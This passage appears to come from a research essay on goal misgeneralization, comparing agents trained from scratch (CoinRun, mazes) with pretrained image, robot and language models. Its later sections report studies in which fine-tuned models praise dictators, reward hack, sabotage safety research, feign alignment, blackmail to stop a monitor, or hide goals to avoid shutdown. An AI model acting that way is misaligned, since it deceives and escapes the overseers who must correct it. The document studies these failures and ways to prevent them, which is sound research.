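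Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal internally. Rohin Shah's team deliberately required that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal, because they regard failures by a model that isn't as failures of capability.

One of their examples clearly meets it. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues. In each, the model asked the user for two unknown values and then evaluated an expression. When the expression was "6 + 2", with no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It could do the sum, but its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question first.

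They also count spurious correlations in image classification as goal misgeneralization. Their examples include classifiers that detect rulers instead of skin tumors and snow instead of wolves. For every such case, they list the model's capability as "image feature detection". That is a much looser standard than requiring that the model can be quickly tuned to recognize tumors, and a Waterbirds network can meet one standard but not the other.

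### The moved coin

Langosco's team trained their agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained from scratch for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. Their only reward was 10 for reaching the coin.

When the coin lay at a random reachable spot, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline meant to show how often an agent gets it by accident. When Rohin Shah's team made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward. The coin therefore attracts these agents weakly at most.

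In Langosco's experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. That 2% is about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, compared with 240 conflict images in the Waterbirds training set. In the replication by Rohin Shah's team, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent seek coins anywhere.

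Each of the original agents' networks chooses actions and estimates how much reward is still to come. In a version of the game where the agent could pass through the end wall, it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, but its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Its actions therefore fit the goal "move right", while its reward estimates fit "reach the wall", so one network can learn two different substitutes for the same goal.

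*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to these agents. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once the outcome was guaranteed. The standard agent would keep running to the right even then, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions passes the test.

Without conflict examples, the learned goal can depend on arbitrary details. Langosco's team trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. A follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), traced such preferences to the color channel that an agent happened to use to detect its goal. It also suggests that the outcome can vary with the random seed.

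### Looking for the goal inside the network

Interpretability research gives conflicting evidence on whether CoinRun agents represent the coin. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on standard levels. The researchers reduced the activity of a middle layer to 16 features and labeled each one by looking at the image patches that activated it most. They labeled one "Coin".

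However, every coin in training was at the end of a level, so a feature that detects coins only there would have looked the same as one that detects coins anywhere. The network once mistook a yellow-brown background shape for a coin, but that shape was also next to a wall. The same network runs past moved coins, and none of its main features seems to detect coins regardless of their surroundings on levels with moved coins, although those levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

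Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, concluded that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all. They trained two helper policies on levels with moved coins to decide, at each step, whether the agent should act or an expert should take over. The helper given the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper, which received only the features from the agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins were.

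This evidence is indirect. The second helper may have performed well enough using ledges that it didn't need to detect the coin, and Trinh's team did not fit a classifier to detect the coin from the features. They also used a later layer than the one with the "Coin" feature. Both findings could be right if the middle of the network detects coins and later layers discard the information.

The evidence is much clearer for a maze agent that Langosco's team trained. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested this agent on about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It went to the cheese in 71% of them and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close.

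In the maze-solving agent, 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese's location. Replacing these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single activation by hand often sent the agent to a chosen spot.

This network had therefore learned the intended feature from scratch and used it, but sometimes gave it too little weight. Its training data probably helped, because the cheese moved around within the region and heading for the corner did not always lead to it. Langosco's team found that agents became more likely to seek the cheese as this region grew.

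### Capability failure or goal failure

On one view, the two Waterbirds networks fail in different ways. The from-scratch network fails because it lacks the capability to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The pretrained network can tell them apart but relies on the background anyway, which is the kind of failure people worry about in capable models.

The measurements mostly support this argument under the definition Rohin Shah's team use. Last-layer retraining, a form of quick tuning, works for the pretrained network but leaves the from-scratch one barely better than the best possible classifier that ignores the bird. Tuning the whole from-scratch network might achieve more. Still, Shah's team treat a missing feature as a missing capability. In their example, an assistant that scores flights by cost, number of stops and night travel is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime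 legs, because it has no feature for that.

But the argument doesn't apply to from-scratch training in general. On CelebA, retraining also fixed the from-scratch network, so it was capable of the intended task. The maze agent also had its intended feature.

The reply to this argument, that goal misgeneralization only requires competent pursuit of some other goal, is right about Langosco's definition, as the grid script shows. But the definition from Rohin Shah's team also requires the capability to achieve the intended goal. Even under Langosco's definition, extended loosely to classifiers, the from-scratch network would have to be good at recognizing backgrounds.

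If the from-scratch networks ignored the bird completely, the published scores give a rough estimate of how well they recognized backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues' network would have identified a little over 90% of backgrounds correctly, which is reasonably competent. The ModelDiff networks would have identified 94% of land backgrounds but fewer than half of the water ones, which is hard to describe as competent pursuit of any goal.

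The distinction between capability and goal is also clearer for agents than for classifiers. Recognizing the bird is the whole Waterbirds task, so a network without a bird feature has almost none of the required capability. A CoinRun agent without a coin feature can still run, jump and avoid enemies. It could probably learn to collect moved coins much faster than a network with random weights, which would make it capable by the relative standard of Rohin Shah's team. CoinRun may therefore count as goal misgeneralization even if Trinh's team is right that the agent lacks a coin feature. Fine-tuning a trained agent and a random network on the same few moved-coin levels would test whether the agent learns faster.

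How much the missing feature matters depends on the kind of danger. Langosco and colleagues worry that an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, which it can do without knowing what its designers wanted. Rohin Shah's team are most concerned about a model that hides its goal because it expects people to shut it down for bad behavior. Such a model would need to know what those people consider bad.

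*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an agent can misgeneralize its goal despite having a correct model of the world. If two goals call for the same behavior in every training situation but very different behavior elsewhere, training may produce a robustly capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof assumes that training can produce any capable agent that fits the training situations, so it shows that this outcome is possible but not that it is likely.

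A missing feature can also make some safeguards fail. Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain about its next action. The agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, and asked most often at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain.

### Separating the starting point from the ambiguity

Comparisons of CoinRun with Waterbirds often confound the starting weights with the presence of conflict examples. CoinRun agents start from random weights, and their standard training levels include no conflict examples, so nothing in the data distinguishes the coin from the end of the level as the goal. Standard Waterbirds experiments usually start from pretrained weights and include some conflict examples. The theorem on starting weights gives a reason to expect the lack of conflict examples to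 matter separately from the choice of starting weights.

The table covers all four combinations. The Waterbirds results come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Starting weights | Conflict examples in training | Case | Result at test | Intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | CoinRun, coin always at the end | Agent runs past the coin | Disputed |
| Random | 2% | CoinRun, coin sometimes moved | Far fewer failures | Not measured |
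| Random | 5% | Waterbirds | WGA of 6.9% | Barely decodable |
| Pretrained | None | Waterbirds, 100% correlation | WGA of 38.4% | Present |
| Pretrained | 5% | Waterbirds | WGA of 73.8% | Present |

A few conflict examples made a large difference in CoinRun, but the from-scratch Waterbirds network still misclassified almost all of its worst group. The amount of data and the difficulty of the feature probably explain the difference. The CoinRun agents had about 2,000 levels with moved coins and could attempt them repeatedly, and a coin is a simple object that always looks much the same.

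With pretrained weights, removing the conflict examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 35 points, yet the network still classified birds well on grey backgrounds. So even when the background always matches the bird in training, it doesn't follow that the network lacks the features to recognize the bird. Similarly, a CoinRun agent with a pretrained vision network might well recognize the coin and still run past it.

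Low scores on conflict cases can also come from plain incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this in agents whose training levels rarely separate the intended goal from its substitute. The researchers measured how well the agents achieved the substitute goal, which was never used in training. Agents that failed at the intended goal still did well at the substitute. For Waterbirds, the test on grey backgrounds shows instead that the network can still do the intended task.

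### Robots with pretrained backbones

Recent robot experiments are close to a version of CoinRun with a pretrained network. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and its backbone is pretrained on images and text. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a VLA called π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. These data were fully ambiguous, as in Waterbirds at 100% correlation, because the instruction and the camera position each identified the task. When they gave the instruction for one task but filmed from the other task's position, the robot did the task that matched the camera position.

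Large robot datasets often have this structure, because different laboratories record different tasks in different settings. For two sub-datasets with no overlap, Xing and colleagues measure the correlation between relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera position, by

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the total diversity (entropy) of both factors within the two sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera position, $C=0$ and the correlation is 1. More variety within each sub-dataset lowers this number, but it doesn't create conflict examples. No recording shows a task from one sub-dataset filmed from a camera position in the other.

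*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) trained several VLAs on ambiguous data of the same kind and found large differences between backbones. SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the camera position instead of the instruction. Replacing its backbone with PaliGemma made it the most susceptible of the modified versions. Another replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, scored highest on general benchmarks but often followed the camera position. Pretraining can therefore determine how a model resolves ambiguous data, but a stronger backbone isn't necessarily safer. All these backbones were pretrained, so the experiment doesn't compare pretraining with training from scratch.

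SmolVLA's resistance doesn't extend to every cue. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLAs in familiar scenes with a new instruction. SmolVLA was one of three that still went to the location from the scene's original task. In another test, the requested object and a different one swapped positions. Five of the six models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been during training, much as the CoinRun agent goes to the coin's old location. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

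Recording where the gripper closed helps distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Success rates alone can't do this. For example, *APT* (2026) reports 0% success for π0 and another VLA after changes to object positions or tasks, which could reflect either problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead recombines objects and locations that all appeared in training, so the robot has already learned the movements it needs. One model had learned to move down for a red object, and the word "red" still triggered that movement when the object was at the top.

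Zhang's team then looked for the intended feature inside the models. π0 and π0.5 share the PaliGemma backbone, which attends to an object's new position when given the object's name. π0.5 still did this after robot training, but π0 had lost the ability before the final fine-tuning. Attention is imperfect evidence of what a network represents, so the team also blocked two routes by which the instruction can influence the robot's actions. Under the stricter count they used, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts.

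| Route blocked in π0.5 | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| From the instruction through the image to the action | 0 |
| From the instruction directly to the action | 64 |

π0.5 therefore locates the object and uses its location, but the direct route often overrides it and sends the arm to the old place. When the object stayed where it had been in training, blocking the direct route hardly mattered, and the robot reached it in 199 of 200 attempts. Strengthening the route through the image while suppressing the direct one raised task success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without further training. In π0, blocking either route produced no reaches to the moved object.

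Whether a model has the intended feature, and how much it uses it, thus doesn't depend simply on whether training started from scratch. π0.5 resembles the maze agent, which had the feature but underused it. π0 seems closer to the CoinRun agent that Trinh's team described, although π0's backbone could locate named objects before robot training began.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of earlier training in a more controlled experiment. They trained small agents to reach an object of one color and shape in a maze, then trained copies of them to reach a different object. In both stages, either color or shape could have defined the goal. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for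 it grew stronger and they learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then red rings should prefer red more strongly, and rings less strongly, than one trained on black crosses and then red rings.

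## Fine-tuned language models: which setting they resemble

Fine-tuned language models start from pretrained weights, as the usual Waterbirds network does. If they fail in the same way, they should already contain what they need for the intended behavior, and a small change to the training data should be enough to produce it. Work from 2025 and 2026 tests both predictions, mostly on models that learned something unwanted from a narrow set of examples.

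### Blocking an unwanted concept during fine-tuning

A coding model fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes gives harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. The examples in the standard dataset come from a model that was told to hide subtle vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer might. Each example therefore combines a task (writing vulnerable code) with a persona (someone who means harm), and nothing in the data separates the two.

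In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to prevent such side effects. CAFT finds directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes them throughout fine-tuning. One version finds the directions with principal component analysis, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable features. Both versions need labels for the unwanted concept.

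Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, proposed a method called GRASP that needs no labels:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual with LoRA, which leaves each pretrained weight matrix frozen and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to it.
2. For each matrix, find the input direction $v$ and output direction $u$ that account for the largest part of $\Delta W$.
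3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the pretrained weights. At each step, subtract from the gradient $G$ the part that lies along those two directions:

$$G\leftarrow G-\langle G,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top.$$

The method relies on a difference between the persona and the task. The persona is the same in every example, so it should push the weights in one consistent direction. The task is varied (database attacks, memory errors, passwords left in the code), so its push should spread over many directions. If the persona's average push has size $\alpha$, and the task's has size $\mu$ spread evenly over $r$ directions, the overlap between the directions found and the persona's true directions is at least

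$$1-\frac{2\mu}{\alpha\sqrt r},$$

apart from a noise term that vanishes with more data. With a persona ten times as strong as the task and 25 task directions, the overlap is at least 0.96. If the persona is weak, the bound says nothing. GRASP also has no way of knowing which feature the user intended, since it simply blocks the largest change, so someone has to check what that change represents.

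The table gives the results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The misalignment rates exclude incoherent answers. Without that filter, the rate after ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1%, so most of the low-scoring answers were incoherent. The test used 800 answers, so the gap between 0.5% and 0.0% is only about four answers. The difference in task performance is larger.

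GRASP cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and the model still gave that advice as faithfully as before. A third test used Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP it rose only to 0.40. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also report better financial answers with GRASP, which scored 0.99 on a five-point scale against 0.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning, so GRASP recovered only part of the loss.

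These results suggest that the model learned to give good answers to general questions before fine-tuning, since the insecure-code data contain no such answers and the model still gives them when GRASP blocks the malicious persona. The results are weaker evidence about where the persona comes from, because GRASP takes its directions from a completed fine-tuning run, which could have created them.

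### Cues in vision-language models

Models learn some spurious cues in pretraining, without any skewed target dataset. To collect such cues, Yang, Lee and colleagues (*Escaping the SpuriVerse*, 2025) started from 11,225 visual questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one typical case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model says it is raining. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that a misleading cue could explain. The team generated new images with and without each cue, and kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

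All 15 vision-language models tested did worse than random guessing on the original 124 questions. The best scored 37.9%, compared with 40.7% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models' accuracy ranged from 64% to 85%. The models rely on cues less often than the low scores suggest, because the team selected questions that a strong model had failed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

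Fine-tuning on some cues also helped with cues the models had not trained on. The training set covered about 87 cues, with ten synthetic images for each.

| Fine-tuning images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary images | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen cues | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Images with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
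| The same, mixed with ordinary images | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Fewer than a thousand images therefore changed the models' behavior on new cues, which fits the idea that the models could already detect the relevant features. But both models lost 14 to 17 points of accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues conclude that some of the models' original accuracy on these images came from shortcuts.

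A model could also get this result by learning to avoid obvious answers instead of looking more carefully, because the obvious answer is wrong in every one of these training images. That rule would also work on unseen cues but fail on ordinary images. Last-layer retraining avoids this problem by balancing the groups. Mixing in ordinary images partly achieves the same balance, and it recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

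### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. They named this side effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that their model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

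This looks partly like a spurious-cue failure. Malice and insecure code always occur together in the training data, as bird and background do in Waterbirds at 100% correlation. The security-course version breaks the link, much as conflict examples do. But the network reads a background from the input, whereas a persona is a way of answering. A question about dinner contains no malicious code for the model to react to. Fine-tuning has changed the model's default behavior, which makes the failure look more like the selection of a pattern the model could already produce.

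Nadaf tested whether the pattern exists before fine-tuning, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model was run on the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations between the two runs gave a few "persona" directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51, whereas random directions would overlap by less than 0.001 on the same scale.

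Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something already in the model, but it may have come from earlier assistant training rather than pretraining. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have blocked bad characters in general.

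Nadaf found that subtracting the persona directions from the weight gradients had no effect on the rate of misaligned answers (26.6% versus 26.7%), which appears to contradict GRASP. The results probably differ because the two methods subtract different directions. GRASP subtracts the directions along which an earlier fine-tune changed the weights. Nadaf derived the persona directions from activations, and they overlapped with the weight changes behind the misalignment no more than chance would predict.

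The security-course control also failed to replicate at this scale. Models trained on plain insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The control is important evidence that implied intent matters, so its failure on a smaller model leaves some doubt about how general that explanation is.

Other studies also find that a model's state before fine-tuning partly determines the result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that misalignment training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play in four open-weight models, and weakened features for refusal and safety. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmful a model's answer to each question would be afterward. The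 predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Fine-tuning the same model on different data also changed which questions got bad answers.

### When reward hacking spreads

Reinforcement learning can have a similar side effect. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack, or get the reward without doing the intended task. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned this in coding environments went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Ordinary alignment training made the models behave safely in chat, but *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that misalignment persisted when they worked as agents.

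Opportunities for reward hacking are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during one large training run. Some fixes repaired tasks that didn't work, but others closed loopholes, such as a version history that exposed the correct solution in a coding environment.

When a program can pass the tests without solving the problem, the reward favors the hack, so the conflict examples in effect carry the wrong labels. Any starting weights can lead to hacking under those conditions, and the hack itself is not a generalization failure. We still need to explain why a model that cheats on coding tests also becomes willing to blackmail someone.

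Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to hack were doing so almost every time. Their misalignment rose at the same point, on evaluations that included blackmail to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague for a crime. Misalignment did not rise this way in models that never learned to hack.

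When an instruction during training described hacking as acceptable, misalignment stayed near the level of the models that never hacked. The model still cheated and earned the reward, so cheating alone can't explain the broader misalignment. That seems to depend on what cheating implies about the kind of model that does it, an association presumably inherited from pretraining. The instruction isn't fully reliable as a remedy, since Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute saw no measurable benefit from it on the models they tested.

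Jose and Stastny then tried to change the association in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that hadn't been trained on these documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

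Other documents that linked hacking to consequentialist ethics did have the intended effect of making models that learned to hack reason in more consequentialist ways. This suggests that adding a new association may be easier than overriding an old one. However, the comparison involves one model and two quite different topics, and the documents about hacking had already slightly increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

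### Pretraining on different text about AI

The cleanest way to measure how much the starting point matters is to vary pretraining and keep everything afterward the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

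In the test, each model had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
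| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same assistant training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. Under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added stories of aligned AI. The gap between them was now 25 points, about 70% of the original 36.

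The effect did not always carry over through assistant training. Afterward, the model pretrained with extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behavior more clearly may be easier to train out of it. Timing mattered little, since adding documents only in the last 1% of base training left the finished model within 2 points of one trained on them throughout.

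This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of starting points in language models, but it compares different kinds of pretraining with each other, not with random weights. The team trained each version once. The scenarios offer only two choices, so the 45% for ordinary text is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and part of the improvement could come from the model better recognizing which answer is the aligned one. Assistant training included no reinforcement learning. The aligned documents also did not protect the model from emergent misalignment in the team's tests.

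In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with complete control over the data. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on artificial tasks with two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily called misaligned. They then trained it to give the aligned answer in every domain, and finally the misaligned answer in one domain.

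As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining increased from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misalignment to other domains rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far misalignment learned later spreads, but the effect depends on the task. The answers have no moral content, so the experiment can't show anything about inherited ideas of good and bad behavior.

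### Two motives that fit the same data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to repeating the Waterbirds experiments with a language model. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can either follow a charter that shares the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They first trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents describing dispatchers with one motive or the other, then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

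In test cases where the motives conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, usually made the choice that fit the motive in its training documents. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on the charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. The theorem on starting weights predicts this for fully ambiguous data, though it covers only linear models.

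The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favored the other motive. The charter model went from choosing the charter's crew 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%. So 164 examples cancelled most of the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. The theorem predicts this too, since only one motive now fits all the data. The effect may be weaker on the profit model because the charter, with its several rules, is harder to learn than picking the lowest price.

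In standard Waterbirds, the background stays useful despite the conflict images because some birds are hard to recognize. There are no such hard cases for the dispatcher's motives, because the prompt states both the prices and the facts needed to apply the charter.

### Reasons to use the pretrained setting

Language models often retain the intended concept after they have stopped acting on it. In chat, the charter model with 2% conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model without them. In a related test with written reasoning, models sometimes quoted the charter word for word but then picked the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. In either case, the models resemble the Waterbirds network that recognizes birds on a grey background much more than one that never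 learned about birds.

Moderate amounts of data can also restore good behavior. Askin and colleagues used bad examples from one topic and type of task to make larger models misaligned, then trained them on good examples from another. In most combinations, misaligned answers fell nearly to zero, even when the good examples were unrelated to the bad ones. This is hard to explain unless the good behavior already existed in a general form. A network trained from scratch on one of these small datasets would have no such behavior to restore.

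Claims that a few dozen examples are enough should be treated with caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned a model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the lengths matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second attempt succeeded. Askin's team had about 4,100 training examples for each combination of topic and task, which is a safer guide to how much data is needed.

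### Where the comparison with image backbones breaks down

Most of this evidence comes from short fine-tuning runs, whereas leading models also go through long reinforcement learning. That longer training might build features that pretraining did not supply, as it does in a CoinRun agent that starts from random weights. In the available experiments, reinforcement learning weakens the influence of the starting point. In a version of the dispatcher experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

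OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to *Alignment Pretraining* from March 2026, offers similar evidence. Baines and colleagues report that the benefits of documents about aligned AI tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and that they found no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Reinforcement learning can also have broad good effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that training on beneficial traits improved behavior well beyond the training domains.

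None of this shows that reinforcement learning creates new features. The dispatcher model could still recall the charter, which suggests that the training mainly changed how it used that knowledge. But the runs were short (256 steps for the dispatcher with written reasoning, 24 for the coding problems). Comparing a model's features before and after a much longer run would be more informative, but none of these studies did so.

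Size is another difference. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, a few thousand times fewer than the largest dispatcher model. Size affected the dispatcher results too, since documents about the charter did not change the behavior of a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose the team tried. Language models also inherit expectations from pretraining about how AI systems behave and what cheating implies about them. An ImageNet backbone may associate gulls with water, but it has no comparable expectations about networks that make this mistake.

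The most serious problem is that an intended goal may not be a feature like "waterbird". The charter has seven clauses. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that required only five of them, the models learned those five almost perfectly. On the other two, which the models knew only from documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the documents raised compliance from 26% to 37%. Knowing these two clauses and following the other five was not enough to make the models follow them reliably. Honesty and respect for human oversight are much less well defined than the charter, so detecting either concept in a model's activations with a classifier may be weak evidence about whether the model has a usable goal.

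This also makes the standard repair, training a new final layer, harder to transfer to language models. It works on Waterbirds because the final layer receives all the features and the label is a single choice. A language model's final layer predicts the next word, and no single layer determines whether the model is honest. Nadaf prevented misalignment entirely by blocking the persona directions during fine-tuning. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the weights afterward failed.
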